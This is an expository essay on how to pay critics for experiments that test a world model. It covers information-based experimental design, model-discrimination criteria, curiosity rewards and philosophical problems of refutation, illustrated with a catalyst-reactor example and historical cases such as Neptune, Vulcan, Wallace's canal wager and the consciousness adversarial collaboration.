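A test's expected information is greatest when the critic has an even chance of winning, and is the same at 15% as at 85%. But if critics are paid only when they win, their expected pay keeps rising with their chance of winning, so it is highest for tests whose result everyone can already guess.

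Defenders of win-based pay can reply that the scheme exists because the two parties disagree. Suppose the principal puts the chance of decay at 5% and the critic puts it at 95%. The expected information from the test is only 0.29 bits if calculated from the principal's probability. It is about 4.1 bits if the critic is right about the chance of decay, because the principal will then probably have to abandon a confident belief. Lindley's formula requires a single set of probabilities and does not settle whose to use. Win-based pay avoids the question by letting the critic bet its own money on its own probabilities.

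### Designs for telling models apart

Statisticians have also developed rules specifically for choosing between rival models. *Computing T-optimal designs via nested semi-infinite programming and twofold adaptive discretization* (Mogalle, Seufert and colleagues, 2022) traces the history of these rules and applies them to chemical engineering, where heating a large batch reactor for one experiment can take a lot of time and energy.

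Hunter and Reiner proposed the earliest rule on record, which is to fit both models to the existing data and then run the experiment for which the fitted models' predictions differ most. If the laboratory can observe the catalyst for up to 20 hours, it would follow this rule by taking a reading at 20 hours, when the predictions differ by 0.63.

The rule assumes that every reading is equally precise. Suppose the sensor fouls over time, so that its standard error is 0.05 at ten hours but 0.15 at 20. The gap is 7.9 standard errors at ten hours and 4.2 at 20, so the earlier reading is better. Box and Hill accounted for differences in precision by using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how easily data from one probability distribution can be distinguished from data from another. When both models assume the same normally distributed errors, the divergence equals half the square of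 the gap in standard errors, which is 31 at ten hours and 8.9 at 20.

Box and Hill's method also handles more than two models. It chooses experiments one at a time, using earlier results, and each choice maximises a weighted sum of the divergences between pairs of models. *KL-optimum designs* (Aletti, May and Tommasi, 2014) describes this as maximising the expected change in entropy, which is close to Lindley's idea.

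In 1975 Atkinson and Fedorov introduced T-optimality. The experimenter treats one model as true, with fixed parameters, and leaves the other model's parameters free. Here f₁ is the critic's account, f₂ is the incumbent model with adjustable parameters θ₂, and the design puts a share wᵢ of the readings at each condition xᵢ. The value of the design is

T(ξ) = min over θ₂ of Σ wᵢ [f₁(xᵢ) − f₂(xᵢ, θ₂)]²,

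and the best design is the one that makes T as large as possible. In effect, the critic chooses where to measure, a defender of the incumbent model adjusts its parameters to fit the critic's predictions as closely as possible, and T is the squared gap that remains.

Without the refit, a critic could score well just by finding a wrong parameter value. The disagreement that remains after the best refit comes from structure, at least under the conditions tested.

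T-optimality assumes normally distributed errors. López-Fidalgo and colleagues removed this assumption in 2007 by replacing the squared gap with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, still measured after the best refit. Aletti and colleagues note that the 2007 version works with any error distribution, whether or not one model is a special case of the other. Designers can vary what they do to a system as well as when they measure it. *A Closed-loop Framework to Discriminate Models Using Optimal Control* (2026) proposes a method for systems whose input experimenters can control while recording the output over time. In the reactor, that could mean changing the feed rate during the test.

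### The reactor when the constant can change

In the earlier examples, the incumbent model predicted an activity of exactly 1, so a reading of 0.61 at ten hours was enough to refute it. If its defenders may instead choose any constant, they can say that the activity was 0.61 all along and that somebody overestimated the speed of the reaction. The refitted model matches the single reading perfectly, so the reading doesn't establish whether the activity decayed.

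Two readings make the excuse harder to defend if they are far enough apart. The critic's account predicts 1.00 at the start and 0.61 at ten hours. The best single constant is halfway between them, at about 0.80, and misses each reading by about 0.20, so the squared misses add up to (1 − 0.607)²/2 = 0.077. With readings at 0 and 1 hour, the predictions are 1.00 and 0.95, and the squared misses add up to only 0.0012.

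| Times of readings (hours) | Best constant | Total squared misfit | Misfit in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.61 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.98 | 0.0012 | 0.7 |
| 0 and 10 | 0.80 | 0.077 | 5.6 |
| 0, 5 and 10 | 0.80 | 0.078 | 5.6 |
| 0 and 20 | 0.68 | 0.200 | 8.9 |

The last column divides the square root of the total misfit by the standard error of one reading, 0.05. The misfit is about 65 times as large for readings at 0 and 10 hours as for readings at 0 and 1 hour, so a laboratory that stopped after an hour would need about 65 pairs of readings to match the evidence from one pair taken ten hours apart.

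The reading at five hours adds almost nothing to the case against a constant. This follows from a theorem in *Optimal Discrimination Designs* (Dette and Titoff, 2009), which shows that the best places to take readings are where the refitted model's error is largest, even when the model fits as closely as possible. When a constant is fitted to a steady decline, those places are the two ends of the time range. When a straight line is fitted to the curve 1 + x + x³ between −1 and 1, they are −1, −½, ½ and 1, where the best line is off by exactly a quarter. Mogalle and colleagues add that an optimal design never needs more distinct conditions than the number of adjustable parameters plus one, which is two for the reactor.

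Dette and Titoff also show that T-optimal designs give a standard statistical test the greatest chance of detecting a small departure from the simpler model. But these designs often have too few distinct readings to estimate all the parameters of the larger model. In the reactor, readings at 0 and 10 hours would give strong evidence against constant activity, but could not distinguish exponential decay from a straight-line decline. A principal who wants to repair the model, not just learn that it is broken, should ask for more distinct readings than T-optimality requires.

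### Implausible rivals

All these measures depend on the rival account, which the critic writes. If the principal pays in proportion to the predicted misfit, a critic could claim that the catalyst decays ten times as fast, at 0.5 per hour. Activity would then fall to 0.61 in an hour, and the nearly worthless pair of readings at 0 and 1 hour would appear to be worth 0.077. Under win-based pay, this exaggeration would probably cost the critic its deposit, but if the principal pays for the design whatever the result, the critic loses nothing.

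Honest critics can make the same mistake. Dette, Melas and Guchenko (2018), in *Bayesian T-optimal discriminating designs*, warn that a T-optimal design can be very sensitive to the parameter values the experimenter assumes for the fixed model. If the catalyst actually decays at 0.005 per hour, readings at 0 and 10 hours leave a misfit of only 0.0012. They therefore average the criterion over a range of plausible values, as Atkinson and Fedorov had already suggested. A principal who considered rates of 0.05 and 0.005 equally likely would value the ten-hour test at 0.039. Averaging takes a lot of computation because each value becomes a separate comparison between models, but their new algorithm solved problems with more than 240 comparisons.

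The principal can also require the rival account to fit the existing data, as Hunter and Reiner's rule does. Data from the first hour would probably rule out decay at 0.5 per hour, but not a catalyst that works perfectly for nine hours and then stops working. If the principal accepted the critic's claim that this second account had a 50% chance of being true, the ten-hour test would be worth one bit. At a more sensible probability of 1%, it would be worth 0.08 bits.

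So the probabilities should come from the principal or some neutral party. This protects the budget but can leave structural flaws untested. A model often lacks a mechanism because its makers thought it unlikely or never thought of it. If the principal gives every unfamiliar mechanism a probability of 1%, it will pay very little for tests of the omissions it most needs to know about.

### When every listed model is wrong

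Expected information gain can also mislead when everyone is honest. Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025) point out in *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* that the experimenter relies on the model twice, first to choose the experiment and then to interpret the result.

Suppose the principal considers only constant activity and exponential decay. In fact, an impurity reaches the catalyst during the second hour and cuts its activity to 0.61, where it stays. Readings at 0 and 10 hours match exponential decay, so the principal becomes almost certain of it, and the expected information gain of every further experiment falls to nearly zero. Yet a reading at three hours would show 0.61 instead of the 0.86 that exponential decay predicts, a gap of five standard errors. The calculated value of this reading is so low because the principal's two hypotheses don't include what actually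 happened.

Several groups have looked for experimental designs that work better when the model is wrong. Barlas and colleagues replace the usual updating rule with one that can give less weight to suspicious readings, and use the same rule to choose experiments. In one example, the experimenter looks for two hidden objects by measuring the strength of their signals at chosen points. When some readings were corrupt, the new method found both objects and the standard method found neither. The new method also did better in a drug study where each reading had a 50% chance of being an outlier. When the model was correct, the new method did worse than the standard one because it learned more slowly.

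Abdulsamad and colleagues treat experimental design as a game against an adversary. The experimenter chooses a design, and the adversary then considers every data-generating process within a fixed distance of the experimenter's model and picks the one that makes the experiment least informative. The less the experimenter trusts the model, the larger the distance. If the distance has no limit, the adversary can make every result irrelevant, and no experiment is worth running. A principal therefore has to trust its models to some extent to judge one test better than another.

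They tried the method on two problems where the model misjudged the noise. The first was an A/B test, which compares success rates in two groups. The standard design had an average error of 0.106, hardly better than the 0.109 from a random split between the groups, while the best robust version reduced it to 0.071. In the second, a straight-line regression, the error fell only from 0.257 to 0.247, although the standard design already did far better than random choice, which had an error of 0.682. Each robust figure reflects both a different choice of experiment and a more cautious interpretation of the data.

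The errors in both studies mostly concern noise and outliers. In *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2026) tested a wrong structure by fitting a straight line to data from the curve y = 1 + 2x − 0.5x². They show that the line's prediction error has three parts. The first comes from using a line to describe a curve, and no amount of data can reduce it. The second comes from fitting the line to limited data. The third raises the total error when the first two errors point in the same direction and lowers it when they point in opposite directions.

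Their method therefore selects readings that are informative, come from conditions like those in which people will use the model, and make the errors cancel. It predicted better than designs chosen for information alone or at random. It also did best in their own drug study, but when Barlas and colleagues ran it on a drug problem with outliers and misjudged noise, its error was so much higher than the other methods' that they left it off the graph. A design that works with one kind of wrong model may do badly with another.

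Tang and colleagues also have a different purpose from a principal checking a safety proof. They want the straight line to predict as well as a straight line can. The principal wants to find out that the relationship is curved, and readings that make the line's errors cancel could help hide the curve. Abdulsamad and colleagues, in their survey of related work, mention another approach, which adds a flexible component to the model so that it can represent patterns nobody specified. For the reactor, the principal could add a third candidate under which activity changes in some unspecified way. The reading at three hours would then have some value even after exponential decay had passed its first test.

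### Noise and learning progress

The principal could wait for an experiment's result and pay for what it learned, which avoids having to predict the experiment's value. Paying for the incumbent model's prediction errors would not work, because critics would propose measuring things that nobody can predict, like the white noise that traps curious AI agents. The critic's bet prevents this under win-based pay, but a principal who pays regardless of the result needs another solution.

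As Herrmann and colleagues recount, Schmidhuber proposed in 1991 that an agent be rewarded for learning progress, meaning the improvement in its model's predictions after training on the new data. White noise produces large errors that never shrink, so the agent gets no reward for observing it. A 1995 system rewarded the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the model's probabilities before and after each result. This measures how much that result changed the probabilities, whereas Lindley's formula averages over the results that might occur.

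In *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) compared such rewards on a 30 by 30 grid. Each cell in one half always shows the same picture of 200 black or white pixels, which a model can learn. Each cell in the other half shows a new random picture on every visit. After 35,000 steps, they measured how badly each agent's model predicted the learnable half.

| What earned the agent a reward | Average error on the learnable half |
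|---|---|
| Raw prediction error | 7.11 |
| Improvement after one training step | 2.94 |
| Nothing (random movement) | 2.35 |
| Error above an estimated noise level | 1.86 |
| Error above the true noise level | 1.74 |

Guessing one half for every pixel would give an error of 7.07, so the agent with the raw reward had learned almost nothing about the learnable half, and it had soon stopped going there. Rewarding one-step improvement helped a lot but still did worse than random movement, because a single observation gives a very noisy estimate of progress. Bhaskara and Wang propose training a second network to estimate how much error will remain once the model has learned all it can, and rewarding only the error above that level.

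In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) train a second network to estimate how badly the previous version of the model would have predicted each observation. The reward is that estimate minus the current error. They prove, under assumptions that include normally distributed noise, that this reward is zero exactly when the information gain is zero. In a simulated driving task, adding a source of noise reduced the share of situations that their agent explored by 12.4%, from 76.5% to 67.0%. For six other methods, the share fell by between 33% and 86%. Without the noise, four of those six explored more than the new method, so the protection has a drawback when there is no noise to avoid.

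A principal could borrow the idea by paying for how much an experiment improves a model's predictions of fresh data. But measuring only the incumbent model's improvement would miss structural flaws. Suppose engineers fit the constant-activity model to many readings spread evenly over 20 hours. The constant settles at about 0.63, and the model is wrong by 0.26 at hour 20 however much data they add. Because more data doesn't reduce this error, the measure cannot distinguish a missing mechanism from white noise. Bhaskara and Wang acknowledge that their noise estimate also absorbs any error the model cannot reduce. They count this as an advantage because it stops the agent from wasting time on things its network cannot learn, but a critic of world models is looking for that kind of error.

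Repeated measurements can separate the two. If the laboratory measures activity at hour 20 many times, the noise averages out, but the gap between 0.37 and 0.63 remains. The principal should also measure progress across a set of models that includes the critic's account, so that replacing a constant with a decay curve counts as an improvement. Even then, the principal would be paying for an approximation of learning progress. *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026) describes learning progress as an abstract target, and treats prediction error, changes in that error and its own measure as only approximations of it. Critics paid according to any one of these measures will have a reason to look for cases where it diverges from real learning.

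### A small fee and a large reward

The principal can combine the two kinds of payment by offering a small fee for a good design and a much larger reward for a confirmed flaw. Realised information suggests how far apart the two payments should be. Suppose the principal puts the chance of a flaw at 15% and the test settles the question. The principal learns 0.23 bits if the model passes and 2.74 bits, about 12 times as much, if it fails. At a 5% chance of a flaw the ratio is 58 to 1, and at even odds the two results are equally informative. The dispute over what to pay for therefore matters less when the principal has good reason to trust its model, since nearly all the money should then go to critics who find flaws. The fee should be higher for models that the principal seriously doubts.

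The fee also brings in some of the critics whom the deposit keeps out. With a reward of 100, a deposit of 25 and a fee of F that the critic keeps whatever the result, a proposal is worth making if

p > (25 − F)/125,

where p is the critic's chance of winning, ignoring the cost of its effort. A fee of 10 lowers the threshold from 20% to 12%, so a critic with a 15% chance of winning now expects to gain 3.75 instead of losing 6.25.

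A larger fee would attract more of these critics, but it would also make the deposit less effective at deterring baseless proposals. If a sound model fails 5% of tests, a baseless proposal loses 18.75 on average without a fee, so any fee above 18.75 makes such proposals profitable on average. A fee that fully compensated a critic for losing its deposit when the model passes would have to be 25, and the principal would then have to judge the quality of each design itself instead of relying on the deposit.

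Some of that judgement can follow fixed rules. The principal could pay the fee only if the rival account fits the existing data, nobody has already run an equivalent test, and the predictions differ by at least four standard errors after the best refit. In the reactor, readings at 0 and 10 hours would qualify, with a difference of 5.6 standard errors, but readings at 0 and 1 hour would fail, with 0.7. These rules would still allow the account in which the catalyst dies after nine hours, so the principal would have to decide which rival accounts are plausible enough to test. The principal could also pay the fee only for experiments it runs. An AI critic that submitted thousands of passable designs would then earn no more in fees than the testing budget allowed.

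## The objection that no single experiment can condemn a model's structure

Paying for wins and paying for information both assume that an experiment's result is evidence for or against the incumbent model. But according to an old argument in the philosophy of science, nobody ever tests a model by itself. The incumbent model's prediction that the catalyst will still have an activity of 1.00 after ten hours also depends on the sensor, the feed and the sample. If the reading is 0.61, any of these may be at fault rather than the model.

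### A failed prediction and its suspects

The French physicist Pierre Duhem made this argument in 1906, in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory*. Let M be the model, A₁ to Aₙ the auxiliary assumptions, and O the observation that they jointly predict. The test then has the form

(M and A₁ and … and Aₙ) implies O.

If O does not occur, all that follows is

not M, or not A₁, or …, or not Aₙ.

The reactor test needs at least three auxiliary assumptions: the sensor is accurate to within its stated error, the laboratory's feed is as pure as the plant's, and the sample was fresh at the start. A reading of 0.61 could therefore mean that the catalyst decays, the sensor is faulty, an impurity in the laboratory's feed poisoned the sample, or the catalyst was already worn. Logic alone gives no reason to prefer one of these explanations. The critic has the same problem, because it would lose its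 deposit if the sensor were stuck at 1.00, even if the catalyst decayed as predicted.

Duhem's own example was an experiment on light. Newton's followers thought light consisted of particles, and their theory implied that it travels faster in water than in air. The rival wave theory implied the opposite. In 1850 Léon Foucault found that light is slower in water, and many physicists considered the question settled. Duhem replied that Foucault had refuted a group of propositions taken together, and that a physicist could have kept the particles by changing a different proposition about how they behave. He added that refuting one theory does not prove its rival, since the truth may be something nobody has thought of. Einstein had suggested in 1905 that light comes in quanta, an idea that fits neither theory Foucault compared.

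Duhem's problem is uncertainty about which belief to drop after a failed prediction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* calls this "holist underdetermination" and distinguishes it from a second problem, that several theories may fit the same evidence. For example, if children who play violent video games are more aggressive in the playground, the games may make them aggressive, aggressive children may like such games, or something like bullying may cause both. A critic who disputes a causal link in a world model can face both problems at once.

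In 1951 the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended Duhem's point from physics to all knowledge, including mathematics and logic. People can hold on to any statement "come what may", he wrote, if they are willing to change enough of their other beliefs. Laudan, in *Demystifying Underdetermination*, objects that this shows only what logic permits. A developer who explains away ten failed tests by supposing ten unrelated sensor faults has not contradicted itself, but nobody else has a reason to believe it. Duhem would have agreed, since he thought that scientists eventually recognise a hopeless defence through "good sense", but he gave no rule for when they should. A scheme that pays critics needs a more definite rule, or payment will depend on which side persuades the judge.

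### Neptune and Vulcan

Imre Lakatos, a Hungarian-born philosopher who worked in London, tried to distinguish acceptable from unacceptable ways of defending a theory against contrary evidence. He argued that scientists protect a theory's "hard core" by adjusting a "protective belt" of auxiliary assumptions around it, which he considered normal and often wise. An adjustment is progressive if it makes new predictions and observations then confirm at least some of them. If adjustments only accommodate contrary results after they appear, the research programme is degenerating.

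Two episodes in astronomy show the difference. By the 1840s Uranus was straying from the path predicted by Newton's theory. Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England kept the theory and dropped the assumption that astronomers knew all the planets. Le Verrier calculated where an unseen planet would have to be, and in September 1846 Johann Galle in Berlin found Neptune within one degree of that position.

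Mercury's orbit didn't fit Newton's theory either. The point at which the planet comes closest to the sun moves round slightly faster than the theory implies, by about 43 arcseconds a century on modern figures. In 1859 Le Verrier proposed the same kind of repair, one or more unseen bodies inside Mercury's orbit, and an amateur astronomer soon reported seeing a planet cross the sun. Astronomers named it Vulcan and looked for it for decades without finding it. The error was in the structure of Newton's theory, and in 1915 Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for the extra movement without an additional planet.

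The two repairs were hard to tell apart when Le Verrier proposed them. He made both for the same theory, and the success of the first was a good reason to trust the second. Both were respectable because they gave other astronomers a place to look. A principal could apply this standard to a developer who blames the laboratory's feed for a low reading. If the developer is right, a chemist will find the impurity, and a second sample supplied with purified feed will still read 1.00 after ten hours. The developer should then have to name that experiment and put down a deposit on it, as the critic did.

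Lakatos declined to set a time limit for abandoning a programme, because one that looks finished may recover. Astronomers could spend half a century searching for Vulcan because the delay put nobody in danger. A principal about to start up a reactor can't wait that long, so it has to judge how likely each explanation is from incomplete evidence.

### Dividing the blame

Since the 1970s, Bayesian philosophers, starting with Jon Dorling, have answered Duhem by using probability to divide the blame for a surprising result among its possible explanations. Each explanation's share is proportional to how likely it was before the experiment, multiplied by how likely it made the result.

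Suppose there is a 4% chance that the laboratory's feed is impure and a 5% chance that the sensor is faulty. An impurity would have a 50% chance of pulling the reading below 0.80, and a sensor fault would have a 30% chance. Decay at the critic's rate would almost always do so. The table compares a principal who gave decay a 15% chance beforehand with one who gave it 1%. It leaves out the worn sample and the possibility of two simultaneous faults.

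| Explanation of the low reading | Prior of 15%: after the reading | Prior of 15%: after two controls | Prior of 1%: after the reading | Prior of 1%: after two controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalyst decay | 81% | 98% | 22% | 80% |
| Impure laboratory feed | 11% | 1% | 44% | 8% |
| Faulty sensor | 8% | 1% | 33% | 12% |

The first principal should blame the model, while the second has good reason to suspect the laboratory. They disagree because they trusted the model to different degrees before the test, and a single reading can't settle their disagreement.

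Control experiments bring the principals closer to agreement. In the first control, the laboratory puts fresh catalyst on the same sensor and gets 1.00, a result that one faulty sensor in ten would also give. In the second, it repeats the ten-hour run with purified feed and again gets about 0.61, which would have only a 5% chance of happening if an impurity had caused the first low reading. For someone who starts out almost sure that the model is right, these two cheap controls matter more than the original reading did. The second principal now puts the probability of decay at 80%.

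Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, dislikes making the answer depend on prior beliefs. In *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* (1996), she proposes that scientists test each assumption separately and severely. A claim passes a severe test if the data agree with it and would very probably have agreed less well if it were false. To turn a true activity of 1.00 into a reading below 0.80, a sensor has to be wrong by more than 0.20. A check against samples of known activity would almost certainly reveal an error that large. If the sensor passes such a check just before and just after the run, the developer can't reasonably blame it, whatever anyone believed about sensors beforehand.

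Mayo's approach fits the eclipse expeditions of 1919, which Popper admired for their risk. Einstein's theory predicted that starlight would shift by 1.75 arcseconds at the edge of the sun, while the Newtonian figure was about 0.87. One telescope at Sobral, in Brazil, gave 0.93. The astronomers set that result aside because the sun's heat seemed to have distorted a mirror and blurred the star images. They relied instead on a second telescope at Sobral, which gave 1.98, and Eddington's telescope on the island of Príncipe, which gave 1.61. Mayo defends the decision because the astronomers had evidence of the distortion that did not depend on which theory it helped. A 1979 reanalysis of the discarded plates supported them, giving about 1.55. But a Newtonian who had bet on the result could legitimately have complained, because nobody had agreed before the eclipse which plates would count.

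Neither method covers an assumption that nobody has noticed. The laboratory can check the sensor and the feed because someone thought of them. If the catalyst's supplier has changed the recipe without telling anyone, the controls will all pass and the principal will confidently blame the wrong cause.

### Fixing the assumptions before the test

It is easier to decide whether to pay a critic than to decide whether the model's structure or an auxiliary assumption is at fault. The settlement rule can list the auxiliary assumptions and a check for each. If any check fails, the test is void, the critic gets the deposit back, and the laboratory repeats the run. If all the checks pass, the payment depends on the measured result, and later objections cannot change it.

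The checks also make baseless proposals less attractive. Suppose faults would give such a proposal a 5% chance of a false win, and the checks catch nine in ten of those faults. The critic then wins 0.5% of the time, gets its deposit back 4.5% of the time and loses it 95% of the time. With a reward of 100 and a deposit of 25, the critic's average loss rises from 18.75 to 23.25.

The weak point is that a failed check voids the run, so whoever expects to lose might handle the sample carelessly to make one fail. Repeating the run removes most of this advantage but takes another ten hours in the laboratory. For tests that take months or destroy something expensive, the parties would do better to run the checks first, so that they know the instruments work before anyone depends on the result.

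Duhem's objection still limits what the principal may conclude. If the recipe has changed, the principal will pay for a reading of 0.61 without learning why it occurred. But it can pay the critic on the day of the reading and keep investigating the cause for as long as it likes.

Sometimes it does not matter to the principal which assumption failed. The safety proof also relies on auxiliary assumptions, and the plant may share some of the laboratory's. If the plant uses the same type of sensor, a sensor that reads 0.61 for fresh catalyst is also a hazard. The model's defenders are better off only if the fault is confined to the laboratory, and they can test whether it is.

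Changes to a world model are also easier to detect than changes to most of the theories that philosophers discuss. A theory like Newton's is partly in the heads of the people who use it, so they can adjust it without anyone noticing exactly when. But a safety proof refers to one particular set of equations. If developers change an assumption to rescue those equations, they have a new world model, and the verifier has to redo the proof.

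### Poisson's bright spot

In one staged contest between theories, the test a critic chose helped the other side. In 1818 Augustin-Jean Fresnel entered a French Academy of Sciences competition on diffraction, the bending of light around obstacles, which he explained with a wave theory. Siméon Denis Poisson, a judge who favoured a particle theory, worked through Fresnel's mathematics and found a consequence that Fresnel had not drawn: the centre of the shadow of a small round disc should be as bright as if the disc were not there. This looked absurd, but François Arago, another judge, tried it with a metal disc two millimetres across and saw the bright spot. Fresnel won the prize in 1819.

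Poisson met nearly all of the scheme's standards. He derived a risky prediction from the wave theory, which he doubted, and his own view implied a clearly different result. Under win-based pay he would still have lost his deposit, even though his prediction gave the wave theory one of its most famous successes. A fee for good designs makes sense for critics like him.

Duhem's problem hardly mattered in this case because the prediction succeeded. A faulty instrument could easily hide a faint spot, but it would be unlikely to produce one in exactly the right place. The episode did not end the dispute, however. The particle theorists on the committee gave Fresnel the prize without becoming wave theorists, and the historian of science John Worrall has argued that their report made much less of the spot than later retellings do. Two observers had seen such a spot in the eighteenth century, but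 nobody recognised its importance then.

### The wager on the Bedford canal

In January 1870 John Hampden, who believed the earth was flat, advertised in the journal *Scientific Opinion* that he would bet up to £500 that no one could show him a curved railway, canal or lake. The naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace, who had discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, accepted. He recalls in his autobiography that he first consulted the geologist Charles Lyell, who thought a plain demonstration might stop "these foolish people".

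Wallace's design was good. He used a straight six-mile stretch of the Old Bedford canal in Norfolk, with a bridge at each end. He put a telescope on one bridge, 13 feet 3 inches above the water, and a black band at the same height on the other. Halfway between them he set up a pole with a disc at that height and another four feet below it. If the water was flat, the upper disc would cover the band. If it curved as much as the size of the earth implies, the upper disc would appear 5 feet 8 inches above the band, or about 5 feet after allowing for refraction, the bending of light by the air. Refraction could have hidden the curve completely only if it were more than eight times as strong as Wallace assumed. Before the experiment, Hampden, his referee William Carpenter and the umpire, John Henry Walsh, agreed that Wallace's diagram correctly showed what each theory predicted.

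The disc appeared well above the band. Carpenter signed a sketch of the view as accurate but said it proved nothing, because the telescope was not level and had no cross-hair. Wallace borrowed a surveyor's level that had one. Through it, the middle disc appeared below the cross-hair, and the far mark appeared about the same distance below the disc, as they should on a curved surface. Carpenter jumped for joy, because he thought the equal spacing meant the three points lay in a straight line. Hampden refused to look through either instrument and said he trusted Carpenter.

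A letter in the Epsilon collection, apparently by Hampden, offers an even better way to avoid defeat. It argues that even if he and Carpenter admitted a curve between the two bridges, Wallace would not have won if similar curves appeared every five or six miles, because Wallace had undertaken to prove "a curvature and not a series of curves". Supposing that the canal is wavy is the kind of repair Quine had in mind. The supposition could be tested by surveying the next six miles, but neither side had agreed to that test.

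Walsh decided for Wallace. Hampden demanded his stake back, but Walsh paid both stakes to Wallace, and Hampden sued. Hampden won in January 1876, for reasons unrelated to the shape of the earth. The Queen's Bench Division's *Hampden v. Walsh* explains that an 1845 act had made all wagers void, and that a loser who asked for his deposit before the stakeholder paid it over could recover it. Walsh's lawyers argued that this was a scientific experiment, not a wager. The judges called that "altogether untenable", since Hampden's aim was to back his own opinion and none of the money was to go to whoever carried out the experiment. They added that Hampden would have won anyway, because Walsh held the money only as his agent and Hampden had withdrawn his permission.

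Wallace had to repay the stake, and his legal costs came to more than the £500 he had briefly won. Hampden also libelled and threatened him for more than 15 years, and went to prison for it more than once.

The agreed diagram was clear enough to leave an honest umpire in no doubt. The other arrangements failed because each side had appointed a referee, the parties had not agreed which instruments would count, and the loser could take back his deposit after the result. Britain has enforced gambling contracts since 2007, and a principal that pays critics for finding flaws is buying a service, which is quite different from betting. Still, a scheme that takes deposits should make them irrevocable before the experiment starts, and its organisers should ask a lawyer whether local courts would treat the deposit as a stake.

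### Rival theories of consciousness

In an adversarial collaboration, scientists who disagree design an experiment together and write down beforehand what each theory predicts. The largest recent example concerns two theories of consciousness. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with the way a network of neurons acts on itself, and its supporters locate consciousness mainly towards the back of the cortex. Global neuronal workspace theory explains consciousness as the broadcasting of information across the brain, in which the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, plays a large role.

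Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023), in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*, set out the plan, which leading proponents of both theories endorsed. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, report the results from 256 participants, who looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 seconds while watching for a few target images. Researchers scanned 120 of them with functional MRI, which tracks blood flow, and 102 with magnetoencephalography, which records the brain's magnetic field. The other 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls. Neutral teams collected and analysed the data. They tuned their methods on a third of the usable data from the two scanner groups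 and reported results from the rest.

The organisers tried to rule out in advance the other explanations for a failed prediction that Duhem described. Three kinds of measurement made it harder to blame any one instrument, and clearly visible pictures made it harder to blame a weak signal. The proponents also agreed on pass and fail criteria, and on how to interpret the possible outcomes.

| Agreed question | Integrated information theory | Global neuronal workspace theory |
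|---|---|---|
| Where can researchers read off what a person sees? | Category and orientation, from the back of the cortex | Category from the prefrontal cortex, but orientation only weakly and with one method |
| What happens while a picture stays on the screen? | 25 of 657 electrodes at the back stayed active for as long as the picture did, which met the criterion | None of 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted bursts when the picture appeared and again when it vanished |
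| Which regions synchronise? | No lasting synchrony within the back of the cortex | No synchrony with the prefrontal cortex of the predicted kind, though a measure added later found some |

Each theory therefore failed at least one test that its own supporters had endorsed. Their responses followed Duhem's pattern. Supporters of integrated information theory attributed the missing synchrony to sparse electrode coverage, with only 12 electrodes in the relevant early visual areas compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. They also suggested that the synchrony might occur at a lower frequency than they had predicted. Ferrante and colleagues accept that sparse coverage might explain the result, but say that no earlier study had a better chance of confirming the prediction. *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a later paper, argues that the episode taught researchers more about the limits of their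 measurements than about the theories.

The wording of the 2023 protocol gave defenders of the workspace theory a way to discount a missing burst of activity when the picture vanished. It predicted the burst "if this offset is consciously detected", and the task did not require anyone to notice the disappearance. Ferrante and colleagues reply that going from a face to a blank screen is an obvious change in experience, so the theory should account for it. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) side with the defenders in a follow-up protocol for monkeys and mice, *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. They describe this second burst as "not a direct prediction" of the theory and give it little weight.

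The theory's account of what happens between the bursts also changed. In 2023, the theory was that activity could die away while the brain stored the picture silently. By 2026, it was that the workspace actively maintained the picture for as long as the person remained aware of it. This could be a progressive repair by Lakatos's standard, because recordings from single neurons could contradict the new claim. But the workspace theory can pass the new protocol's timing test with the response at onset alone, so the test puts the revised claim at little risk of being refuted.

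Other scientists doubted that the experiment had tested the theories at all. Zimmer (2025) reports in the *New York Times* that Hakwan Lau, a neuroscientist with a theory of his own, reviewed the paper for *Nature* and found it hard to see a meaningful test. Lau then helped write an open letter that called integrated information theory pseudoscience, and 124 experts signed it. The signatories argued that the experiment had not tested the theory's fundamental claims, and some of them made their case at greater length in a commentary, *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?* (Klincewicz, Cheng and colleagues, 2025). Giulio Tononi, who developed the theory, and his colleagues replied that the letter had "much fervor and little fact".

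The objection has some force. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledged that they could not directly test either theory's mathematical core, only claims about where and when it operates in the brain, and that theorists could revise those claims and keep the core. They declined to give a verdict and invited readers to weigh the evidence themselves. Lau told Zimmer he did not have the impression that the results had affected the theories. The neuroscientist Anil Seth thought such a project could, at most, change other people's minds.

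If the two camps had put down deposits, though, the neutral teams could have settled most of them. On the second question, the agreed criteria favour integrated information theory. On the third, both sides fail by the agreed measure, and the workspace theory's supporters could not have claimed the money with a measure added later. A real bet was settled without anyone having to decide which theory was wrong, or which part of it. In 1998 Christof Koch, a neuroscientist who later joined the supporters of integrated information theory, bet the philosopher David Chalmers that researchers would find a clear neural signature of consciousness within 25 years. Koch conceded in 2023 and handed over a case of wine. According to Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness*, the results of the collaboration supported his concession.

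Later collaborations are trying to leave less room for interpretation. Gibbons and colleagues plan to collect data until one hypothesis predicts them at least ten times as well as the other. They will also disrupt the prefrontal cortex, using electrical stimulation in monkeys and light-controlled silencing in mice, to see whether the rest of the brain still represents the stimulus. *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot*, from a separate project, commits its participants in advance to a Bayesian comparison of all their registered predictions.

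The first collaboration took about seven years, with planning starting in 2018, scanning in late 2020, and publication in April 2025. A dispute over a world model might go faster, because the incumbent model already gives numerical predictions and the two sides don't have to negotiate what the model means. It could also go slower if the disputed mechanism is social or economic and they can't agree on what to measure.

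### Markets in replications

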